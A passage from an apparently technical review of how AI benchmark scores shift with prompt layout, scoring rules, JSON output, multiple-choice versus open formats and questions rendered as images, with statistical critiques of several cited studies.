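*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that 12 models are enough for stable estimates of difficulty. It used models of varied capability and up to 32 attempts per model on each item. The two findings can be reconciled because difficulty is the simplest property to estimate, discrimination needs more data, and an estimate can be stable without being accurate for other models. DIF is also harder to estimate than difficulty because it is a difference between two estimates that both contain error.

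As a rough calculation, suppose models solve a puzzle about half the time in both versions. The estimated change in difficulty then has a standard error of about 2.8 / √n logits, where n is the number of independent models. With 12 models, that is 0.8 logits. The threshold for a category C effect is 0.64 logits, so an effect that ETS would call large can be smaller than the standard error. A study would need about 80 models for an effect of 0.64 logits to be two standard errors from zero. Few studies have that many models that can read both text and images.

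Repeated runs do not solve this. Twelve models with eight runs each give 96 rows, and a program that treats the rows as separate test-takers will report a standard error of 0.3 logits instead of 0.8. The first section described the same mistake in a personality study that gave one model a questionnaire a hundred times. Repeated runs do show precisely how those twelve models behave, which may be all that a company choosing among them needs, but they add very little information about how a thirteenth would behave. The analysis should therefore group the runs by model. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents made five attempts per task, Bulut used the number of successes out of five as a single observation. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly extends the 2PL model to accept fractional scores as well as right and wrong answers.

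Even different models are often not independent. Developers release several sizes of one model, fine-tune each other's open weights and train on overlapping data. Thomas and Thomas acknowledge that errors are correlated across models, and chose theirs from five providers to reduce the problem. Survey statisticians have a formula for the effective sample size when respondents come in families of m members whose answers correlate by ρ:

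n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Twenty models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, provide about as much information as 7 independent models. If all the models in one family use the same image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process, they may all fail the same puzzles. An analyst who counts them separately would mistake the effect of one engineering decision for a general fact about AI models. Adding a family term to the mixed model gives a more realistic estimate of uncertainty, although four families provide little data for estimating how much families differ.

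The shape of the ability distribution is easier to deal with. Many IRT programs assume that abilities follow a normal curve, but a typical set of AI models may contain a cluster of small ones, a cluster of frontier ones and little in between. Zeileis avoids the assumption with conditional maximum likelihood, which compares test-takers who have the same total score and so does not depend on how abilities are distributed. The ratio T / I in the paired test works on the same principle. However, conditional maximum likelihood requires the 1PL model, in which all items discriminate equally. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that the 2PL model fitted clearly better, yet the abilities estimated by the 1PL and 2PL models correlated at 0.995. The simpler model was therefore good enough for ranking agents, though it may not be for judging single items.

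When only a few models are available, testing groups of items often makes more sense than testing single items. An evaluator who suspects that counting is harder when puzzles are shown as pictures can estimate one effect for all 50 counting puzzles, so that the errors of the individual items partly average out. The estimate is still less precise if the models are related, and the evaluator has to define the groups before seeing the results.

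Jiang and colleagues, as Bulut reports, advise checking a study by simulating data from its own fitted model. For the grid puzzles, the analyst would generate answers for the same number of models and items with no DIF, run the complete analysis and count the false alarms. The analyst would then make a few picture items harder by one logit and count how many the tests detect. Bulut did a version of this for coding agents, with 15 simulated models and 6 scaffolds. The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, but the 95% intervals for untried combinations contained the true value only 82% to 92% of the time. Running such a simulation before the experiment takes very little effort and may show that the study could not detect even a large effect with the planned set of models.

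## How far do scores move when only the text layout or the answer format changes?

The mildest change of encoding alters only a question's layout, not its words, for instance by replacing a colon with a dash or labelling the options 1, 2, 3 instead of A, B, C. Even so, Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, could differ by up to 76 percentage points between layouts of the same task. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which summarises their study, GPT-3.5 differed by up to 56 points. But GPT-3.5's median spread, the gap between the best and worst layouts of a task, was only 6.4 points across 53 tasks and 320 layouts. The 76-point gap is an extreme case from a model that is now three years old. Researchers have since mostly studied what causes such gaps and which models still have them.

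### Separators, labels and the order of options

Most experiments on layout change one feature at a time. In *DOVE* (2025), Habba, Arviv and colleagues instead combined six kinds of option label, seven separators, six option orders, thirteen instruction wordings, and prompts with and without five solved examples, which gave 6,552 versions of each question. They collected about 250 million answers to 100 questions from each of 78 test sets, using small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families.

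On HellaSwag, where models pick the most plausible continuation of a text, OLMo scored from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain a score of 1%. One of the six orders puts the correct answer first in every question. A model that always picks the first option would score 100% in that order and 0% in any order where the correct answer always comes later. Much of the range may therefore come from a preference for one position rather than from punctuation.

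Single features had smaller effects once Habba and colleagues averaged over the other four. For Mistral, the choice of wording changed accuracy by 8 points. The best choice also depended on the model. Greek letters were the best option labels for OLMo but only the third best for Mistral. The term δ in the previous section's mixed model represents this dependence as an extra penalty for one model in one encoding. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models agreed on the best prompt template for only about 30% of datasets. With about six templates per dataset, two models would agree by chance on roughly one in six. Models therefore share some preferences, but an evaluator can't choose a layout on one model and assume that it suits the others.

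Scores varied less when the prompt included solved examples, though ranges of more than 20 points remained. Habba and colleagues released all the answers, which PrismEval later analyzed item by item.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared remedies for sensitivity to layout, using eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tested each task in ten layouts that differed in capitalization, spacing, separators and labels. Two solved examples in the same layout preceded every question.

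The most effective remedy was batch calibration. It averages the probability a model gives each possible answer over many questions, then subtracts the log of that average from the answer's log probability before picking an answer. If a layout makes a model favour "A", the correction removes that bias. It reduced the spread significantly for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all of them. This suggests that layout often changes which label a model favours but has little effect on its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the method assumes that all answers are about equally common, and its performance fell most when 90% of the questions had the same answer.

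Fine-tuning on examples in many layouts raised accuracy much more, but significantly reduced the spread in scores across layouts for only one model. Learning a task better evidently doesn't make a model's scores independent of layout. Averaging each model's probabilities over several layouts reduced the spread for four models.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two larger models on ten of the tasks. The table gives averages over those tasks.

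| Model | Accuracy | Spread between layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

GPT-4.1 was only slightly more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B but had a sixth of its spread, so scores close to 100% alone do not explain why the larger models were steadier. The larger models' spread could still reach 8 to 10 points on individual tasks. Both date from early 2025. The trend suggests that the leading models of late 2026 are steadier still, but these results do not guarantee it.

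### When the scoring program causes the gap

The method used to obtain Gemma 2 9B's answers affected both its average accuracy and how much its accuracy varied with layout. When Seleznyov and colleagues let the model write its answer and compared the text with the correct one, accuracy averaged 55%, ±32 points across layouts (two standard deviations). When they instead took the permitted answer that the model gave the highest probability, accuracy averaged 66%, ±3 points.

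In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from such scoring rules. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

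The usual scoring here compared answer probabilities, the method that had made Gemma steadier in the other study. The two solved examples in the Gemma study may explain the difference. They show the model what an answer looks like, so the permitted answers already have most of the probability. Without them, a model may be about to begin with "The answer is", and the probabilities of the bare letters are then a poor guide to which answer it would give.

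Better scoring also made model rankings steadier, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the models keep the same order. The first two columns of numbers cover the same four open models.

| Benchmark | Probability scoring, 4 models | Judge, 4 models | Judge, 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
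| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Even with the judge, the correlation among the four open models was only 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Adding three stronger commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because strong models outscore weak ones under any template. The judge is therefore less helpful for separating similar models than for separating model generations.

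Results on individual questions can also change while the average stays steady. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark, in all twelve templates. The verdict was the same in every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. A small model is probably partly guessing on questions as hard as those in GPQA Diamond, so a trivial change to the template can change individual answers without changing the average.

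*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a scoring error in the study's own software. The five main models scored between 70.5% and 89.7% on ARC-Challenge with ordinary prompts, but between 9.8% and 19.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scoring program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the response or of its last line, but a model that reasons first often puts it elsewhere. Changing only the scoring program largely repaired the scores.

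Their main result, which they do not attribute to scoring, came from moving the instruction and the list of labels ahead of the text, away from the request for an answer. On two tasks with single-sentence inputs, this lowered all five models' accuracy by 6 to 47 points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% at sorting news into four topics, about what guessing would give. On the two reasoning benchmarks, the same move changed accuracy by at most about 6 points in either direction.

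Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest, but did not test, that a model can mistake a lone sentence for text to continue, while a longer question makes its purpose clear. Mistral-7B scored 43.4% at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so some of its answers may have been neither label. Across ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, size did not reliably predict how stable the scores were. Scale seems to help between an 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4.1, but not among the small models.

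### Changes of wording

Rewording a problem changes more than new punctuation does, but its average effect on scores is often small. *CombEval* (2026) compared counting problems written from a fixed template with natural-language versions that a solver had checked for the same logical structure. Each model scored about the same on both versions. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the share of problems solved in both versions was clearly lower than the score on either version. This gap was smaller for the newest models in the comparison. Part of it would also appear between two runs of the same wording.

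Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* that small changes in language make no significant difference. They wrote 108 yes-or-no questions about geometric figures, such as whether every green figure must be a triangle if every triangle is green. One variant added facts like the number of sides of a triangle. Another kept those facts but replaced "triangle" and "square" with invented words, and a third negated the original question. They gave all four versions to 24 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4 from June 2023. When they compared the results using McNemar's test, every p-value was above 0.1.

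The test had little power to detect a difference of ordinary size. Suppose a model changes between right and wrong on 20% of the questions, or about 22 of 108. McNemar's test then reaches significance at the 5% level only if at least 16 of those changes go in one direction and 6 in the other, a difference of 9 points. The true difference must be about 12 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or 15 points if the model changes on 30% of the questions. GPT-4 scored 76.2% with ordinary names and 68.8% with invented ones. If 20% of answers changed, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true loss of that size, 7.4 points.

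Raganato and colleagues also excluded the pairs of versions that had already differed in a comparison of accuracies. One excluded pair was for Qwen1.5-72B, whose accuracy fell from 71.3% to 61.1% with invented names. The finding that no p-value was below 0.1 therefore applies only to the remaining pairs.

McNemar's test also doesn't measure how often a model's answers change, which is what the researchers wanted to know. It tests whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other, so 30 changes each way would give a statistic of zero, even though the model would have changed its answer on more than half of the questions. And some of the stability is trivial. With solved examples in the prompt, one small Gemma model scored 49.07% on all four versions, exactly what it would get by always answering "yes".

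In the published scores without solved examples, 18 of the 24 models did worse with invented names than with ordinary ones, five did better and one stayed the same. The average loss was 2.9 points. A sign test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.01, though it treats related models as independent. The study is good evidence against very large score changes in most of these models, but the combined results suggest that unfamiliar words have a small systematic effect.

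### The same content as prose, Markdown, JSON or YAML

Developers often give models structured data, and the same data can be written as plain text, Markdown, JSON or YAML. In 2024, He and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on a code translation task varied by up to 40% between such formats, while GPT-4's varied less.

More recent averages hardly differ. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) tested agents that look up information in files. Accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON, a compact format designed for language models. The differences were not statistically significant. Single models varied more:

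| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 80% | 79% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60% | 72% | 59% | 61% |

Markdown was the best format for Llama 4 Scout and the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the two effects partly cancel in the average. Some of this variation is chance. With 100 independent questions per format and a true accuracy of 75%, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of four scores is about 9 points even if the format has no effect. The gaps of 12 and 13 points for Haiku and Scout may reflect a real format effect, but the gap of about 5 points for Opus could easily be noise.

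*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) found even smaller differences. Ten models checked whether medical reviews followed a reporting checklist. Average accuracy stayed between 78.7% and 79.7% whether the models received the checklist as Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text. Without the checklist it was 45.2%, so the models did use its content. The study did not vary the format of the reviews themselves.

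The output format seems to matter more than the input format. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) tested models that read descriptions of software functions and wrote calls to them, each in JSON or YAML. Whichever format they read, models did better when they wrote JSON than when they wrote YAML. Because the task was to produce correct syntax, the result concerns how well models write YAML rather than how well they understand it.

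### Answers in JSON only

Software that uses a model's answer often needs it in JSON. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that such format requirements lower reasoning scores. Researchers still disagree about whether scores fall and, if they do, whether the request or the enforcement causes the drop.

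Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, attribute most of the drop in scores to asking for a format rather than enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic and asked for answers as free text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, without a separate reasoning phase. For six open models, 76 of 144 comparisons with free text showed a significant difference, and free text scored higher in 72 of those. In a direct comparison, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no average loss when asked for a format.

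The averages understate how many answers changed. Under the request alone, the open models missed 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. Their overall accuracy fell by only a few points, so they must also have correctly answered many questions they had missed in free text. Some answers would also change between two runs in the same format.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion based on tests of three open models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by anywhere from −3.4 to +5.7 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

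Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement does no harm in a fair comparison, and prove it under certain conditions. Let P be the probability that a model writes the correct answer in the correct format, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability that it gives to the permitted tokens at each step along the way. Blocking the other tokens and rescaling the rest changes the probability to:

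P(with enforcement) = P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z is at most 1, so dividing P by Z can't give a result smaller than P. For example, if a model would write the correct answer with probability 0.6, and enforcing the format removes a 20% chance of a formatting error at one step, the new probability is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

The proof holds only if the format permits the correct answer and the reasoning before the answer is the same in both conditions. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, so part of the gain comes from answers that a more lenient scorer would have accepted. When a model has to reason inside the JSON, the blocked tokens can change its reasoning, and the proof no longer applies. That could be why Llama-3.1-8B lost 25 points. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected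 format were the same. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, rose from 60.7% to 66.1% on a puzzle about the last letters of names.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) separates the effect of format from the effect of instruction length. One prompt briefly asked for step-by-step reasoning. A second asked at length, in ordinary prose, for a restatement of the problem, the known values, the approach and verified steps. A third asked for the same things as JSON fields. The table gives accuracy on 100 hard competition problems.

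| Model | Short prompt, free text | Long prompt, free text | Long prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On easy school problems, no format had a significant effect. Fan concludes that JSON takes up capacity that a model near its limit needs for reasoning. But Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free text, so accuracy alone did not show which of them had spare capacity. The explanation is hard to test if the only evidence of spare capacity is that the format doesn't lower a model's score.

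Haiku lost 36 points with JSON in Fan's experiments but gained about a point on competition mathematics in those by Lee and colleagues. Fan's problems were harder, but the main reason for the difference is probably the limit on answer length. Much of Haiku's loss occurred because the limit cut off its long JSON answers. Using the same limit for both formats can therefore be unfair if it cuts off answers in only one of them. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with four times the limit, so truncation does not explain every case.

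Fan recovered most of the loss by letting models reason in free text first and convert the answer afterwards, as did Lee and colleagues. In one batch of tests, Haiku scored 82.0% this way and 54.3% when it reasoned and formatted at the same time. The disagreement therefore comes largely from what each experiment held constant. Formatting only the final answer lowers scores little or not at all, but imposing a format on the reasoning can lower weaker models' scores substantially.

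Even strong models may lose a little accuracy when they answer in JSON. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in these comparisons, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This was a net loss of 7 correct answers out of 133. The loss is statistically significant if 7 right answers became wrong and no wrong answers became right (McNemar's statistic is 7.0), but it could be chance if 12 became wrong and 5 became right (2.9).

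### Multiple choice against open answers

Removing the answer options from a question changes the task more than any layout change does, because the model has to produce an answer instead of recognising one. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave 220 questions to DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with and without options. Three of the five tests concern safety. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the sycophancy test measures whether they side with a user's stated opinion. The figures are the shares of correct or safe answers.

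| Test | Multiple choice | Open answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |

The same format change made MMLU harder (about −0.6 logits) and BBQ much easier (about +3.2 logits), so no single correction for multiple choice could fit both.

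Guessing accounts for part of the drop on MMLU. If models know the answer to 76.2% of the questions and guess blindly among four options on the rest, their multiple-choice score should be 76.2 + 23.8 / 4, or about 82.2%. That explains 6 of the 9.2 points. To reach their actual multiple-choice score of 85.4%, they must pick correctly on about 39% of the questions they can't answer without options, as if they had narrowed the options down to two or three.

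Gringras cites two other results that suggest models often eliminate options in this way, looking for the least implausible one. Chandak and colleagues found that models can often answer popular benchmark questions from the options alone. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above", accuracy fell by up to 70.9%. The extra points are not all luck, though, because recognising an answer without being able to recall it also counts as partial knowledge.

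On the safety tests, the answer options can lead a model to a wrong answer. In 32 of the 60 BBQ questions, the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer, and the safe response is to say so, which the models nearly always did when answers were open. These questions account for 76% of the gap between the formats. Gringras explains that multiple choice sometimes forces a biased choice, but the standard version of BBQ includes an "unknown" option. If the questions kept it, the models could have chosen it but were drawn to the named people instead. The options on TruthfulQA similarly include the popular misconception.

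The format also changed comparisons between models. On BBQ, the models ranged from 78.3% to 86.7% with answer options but only from 97.5% to 100% without them, so the open version barely separated them. On the sycophancy test, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% with open answers, so a developer could present either model as the less sycophantic by choosing the format.

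Scoring rules are another possible cause. A program can read off an option letter, but an open answer has to be judged right or wrong, and a lenient judge would raise the open scores. Gringras had GPT-5.2 rescore 200 answers, and it agreed with the original scores 91% of the time and was about 4 points stricter. Correcting for this would widen the gap on MMLU but narrow it on the safety tests, so Gringras's claim that the correction would strengthen the findings is true of MMLU but not of the safety tests. The correction would be too small to remove the gap on BBQ, where the two judges agreed almost perfectly.

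The questions about AI were meant to rule out lenient scoring, because their scores differed by only one point between formats. But if they had four options, guessing alone should have made the multiple-choice score about 6 points higher than the open-answer score. In that case, either the wrong options were unusually tempting or the scoring of open answers was somewhat generous.

An evaluator can also change the format without noticing. Gringras tested how scaffolds affect safety scores. One scaffold split each question into parts for separate calls to the model, and safety scores fell by 7.3 points. However, the scaffold passed the answer options to at most 4% of those calls, so the models were answering open-ended questions while the evaluator scored them as multiple choice. Passing the options along recovered 40% to 89% of the loss in the four models whose scores had fallen most.

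### One question in four formats

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, asked whether training can make answers less dependent on format. They took 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and had language models rewrite each one in multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open formats, with three wordings per format. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. Human annotators judged that 91.7% of a sample of rewrites preserved the intended answer, so some apparent failures are faults in the rewritten questions.

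They fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on all four formats or on multiple choice only. The multiple-choice training set was 1.9 times the size of the basic one, to match the size of the set in another condition, in which 30% of the questions appeared in all four formats.

| Share solved | Before training | Multiple choice only | 30% in four formats | All in four formats |
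|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| True or false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 73.9% | 77.5% |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Open question | 26.6% | 26.6% | 30.7% | 34.2% |
| All four formats | 12.08% | 12.09% | 16.95% | 19.61% |

The column for 30% refers to a random choice of questions. Choosing the most format-sensitive questions instead raised the last figure to 17.75%.

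The share of questions a model solves in all four formats can't exceed the share it solves in the hardest one. Before training, the model solved 24.8% of the questions in the hardest format, fill-in-the-blank, and about half of those in every other format too. It therefore solved 12.08% in all four formats, compared with the roughly 2% expected if success in one format were unrelated to success in another, so the formats measure something in common. After training on all four, its score in the hardest format rose to 32.5%, and the share solved in all four rose to 19.61%, or 60% of that score. The model both answered more questions correctly in each format and became more consistent across formats.

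Liu and colleagues also report that the share of questions solved in at least one format rose from 76.7% to 92.2%. This figure is less informative, because a model guessing at random on every true-or-false wording would get at least two of three right for half of the questions.

Training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but left the open-ended score on the same questions unchanged. A developer who saw only the multiple-choice score could conclude that the model had gained knowledge, when it had mainly become better at multiple-choice questions.

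Training on several formats also helped Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the share of questions it solved in all four from 6.7% to 13.4%. GLM4-32B, a larger version of the first model, rose from 26.0% to 31.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, GLM4-9B improved only from 23.4% to 24.6% on open questions. Most of what it had learned seems to apply to questions like those in the training set.

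## Do models answer the same question as well when its text is shown as a picture?

A multimodal model accepts both text and pictures, but it converts them into vectors, or long lists of numbers, in different ways. For text, a program called a tokenizer splits the question into tokens, each of which has its own stored vector. For a picture, an image encoder usually cuts the image into small patches and converts them into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as those for text. The language model then processes all the vectors as one sequence. If the picture shows a printed question, the model has to recover the words from the visual tokens while working out the answer.

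*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) shows that a picture of a question can take far more tokens than its text, or fewer. InternVL3-14B, an open model, used about 1,600 visual tokens for questions that took about 160 text tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-32B used 104 visual tokens for low-resolution pictures of questions that took 142 text tokens, and was 1.8 points more accurate with the pictures than with the text.

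### Three versions of one question

Van Sprang and colleagues built the benchmark REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests) from MMLU, ARC and GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics problems) questions, plus 150 new puzzles made of simple equations. Each question came as text, as a picture, or with one part as text and the other as a picture. They used sharp black print on white, left out long questions and mathematical notation, and asked each of 15 models to transcribe every picture. The main results cover only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly. This rules out unreadable print as the cause of a wrong answer, though a model may still misread a question while solving it.

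They report three measures:

- Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) = questions with the same answer in all three versions / all questions
- Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) = questions solved in one or two versions / questions solved in at least one
- Max Modal Coverage (MMC) = questions solved in at least one version / all questions

RER is a form of cross-format agreement, so it counts shared errors as well as shared successes. CFR and MMC count only correct answers. Multiplying MMC by (1 − CFR) gives the share of questions a model solves in all three versions. On GSM-Symbolic, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an MMC of 85.9% and a CFR of 57.3%, so it solved all three versions of only 36.7% of the questions.

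Average RER across the four question sets ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. The table shows seven of the models, with their accuracy on MMLU and the new equation puzzles.

| Model | RER | MMLU, text | MMLU, picture | Equations, text | Equations, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 85.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
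| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small | 73.6% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 84.4% | 77.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 81.6% | 78.4% | 42.7% | 49.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 47.0% | 31.4% | 13.3% | 17.3% |

Mistral Small solved between 60.7% and 62.0% of the equation puzzles in each version, but solved only about 39% of them in all three versions. That is still well above the 23% expected if success in one version were unrelated to success in the others. Some of the disagreement between versions is probably chance variation between runs, which RER does not separate out.

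Phi-4's results on ARC look different. It solved 59.9% of the questions as text, 48.5% mixed and 35.0% as pictures. If success in one version were unrelated to success in the others, it would have solved 10% of the questions in all three versions and 87% in at least one, close to the actual 11% and 86%. A question that is hard in one version is normally hard in the others, so this pattern suggests that many of Phi-4's failures had little to do with the questions. Some may have been answers in the wrong layout, which REST counts as errors. Phi-4's RER of 14.9% is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning.

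Across all the sets, models did significantly better with text than with pictures. But the older benchmarks have circulated as text for years, so models may have seen their questions in that form. The equation puzzles were new, and on those nine models did better with text and six with pictures. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that text has an inherent advantage and that prior exposure is not the main reason for it. The new puzzles support this for some models, such as the two Gemma models, which scored 8 and 18 points lower with pictures, but they provide little support for it across models in general.

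They also compared the open models' internal vectors for photographs, written labels and the matching words. Models that represented matching content more similarly tended to have a higher RER. Less similar representations may explain part of the inconsistency, but better training could also produce both the similarity and the higher RER, and they did not change the vectors to test whether the answers would change.

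### Separating reading from solving

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied why models score lower when text is shown as a picture. They tested seven models on seven benchmarks. Five were plain text, which they rendered as images: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The other two came with pictures of real documents. They used five input modes: text alone, a picture alone, a picture with the instruction as text, and two in which the model transcribed the picture.

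In one transcription mode, the model copied out the text and solved the problem in a single response. In the two-pass mode, it only transcribed the picture at first, then received its own transcript as a new text question. The two-pass mode is more informative. If the model can't read the picture, its transcript will contain errors and the score will stay low. If the score returns to the level it reached on the original text, the model could read the picture well enough, and its difficulty was in how it approached solving a problem shown as a picture.

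The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the picture also contained a request to think step by step.

| Model | Text | Picture | Picture, instruction as text | Two passes | Picture with step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 68.2% | Not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
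| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 94.8% | 87.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 55.1% | 73.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when the problem was shown as a picture but regained all of them when it worked from its own transcript of the picture, so it could evidently read the problems. GPT-5.2 lost at most 1.4 points on any of the five rendered benchmarks when everything was in the picture.

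The two-pass mode also affects scores in ways unrelated to how well a model reads. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the problems directly from the picture, so it must have read nearly all of them, yet it scored 68.2% in two passes. The procedure itself must have caused that loss. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B scored higher with their own transcripts than with the original text, which accurate reading can't explain because a perfect transcript would be identical to the original. A score that recovers in two passes is therefore good evidence that a model can read the picture, but a low score does not show that it can't.

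Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 4.5% is the oddest score in the table. The model solved about 95% of the same problems both as text and as pictures, so it could do the mathematics and read the pictures. In REST, which used step-by-step prompts for every version, it scored 93.6% on similar problems as text, 93.1% mixed and 93.0% as pictures. The prompt is therefore a likelier cause of the low score than the mixture of text and picture. Sun and colleagues asked for only the final answer between two tags and did not ask for any working, which a model could easily take as a request for the bare answer.

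### Do pictures stop models from reasoning?

Sun and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on pictures to shortened reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters when it received text and 32 when it received a picture. Without intermediate steps, it could not catch arithmetic mistakes. On ARC, its answers also shrank, from about nine words to four, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. That fits the explanation, since ARC's school science questions need less working than GSM8K's multi-step arithmetic.

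InternVL3-8B does not fit the pattern of shorter responses to pictures. On GSM8K it wrote slightly more for pictures than for text, 142 words against 131, yet its score fell from 78.0% with text to 42.5% with pictures. Its wrong answers to pictures were about as long as its right ones. On MMLU it wrote 5 words for text and scored 59.8%, but wrote 122 for pictures and scored 33.9%. Sun and colleagues explain that on MMLU it often copied out the question before answering, so word count is a poor measure of how much it reasoned. If it did the same on GSM8K, shortened reasoning could still have caused the drop there, but the response lengths aren't evidence that it did.

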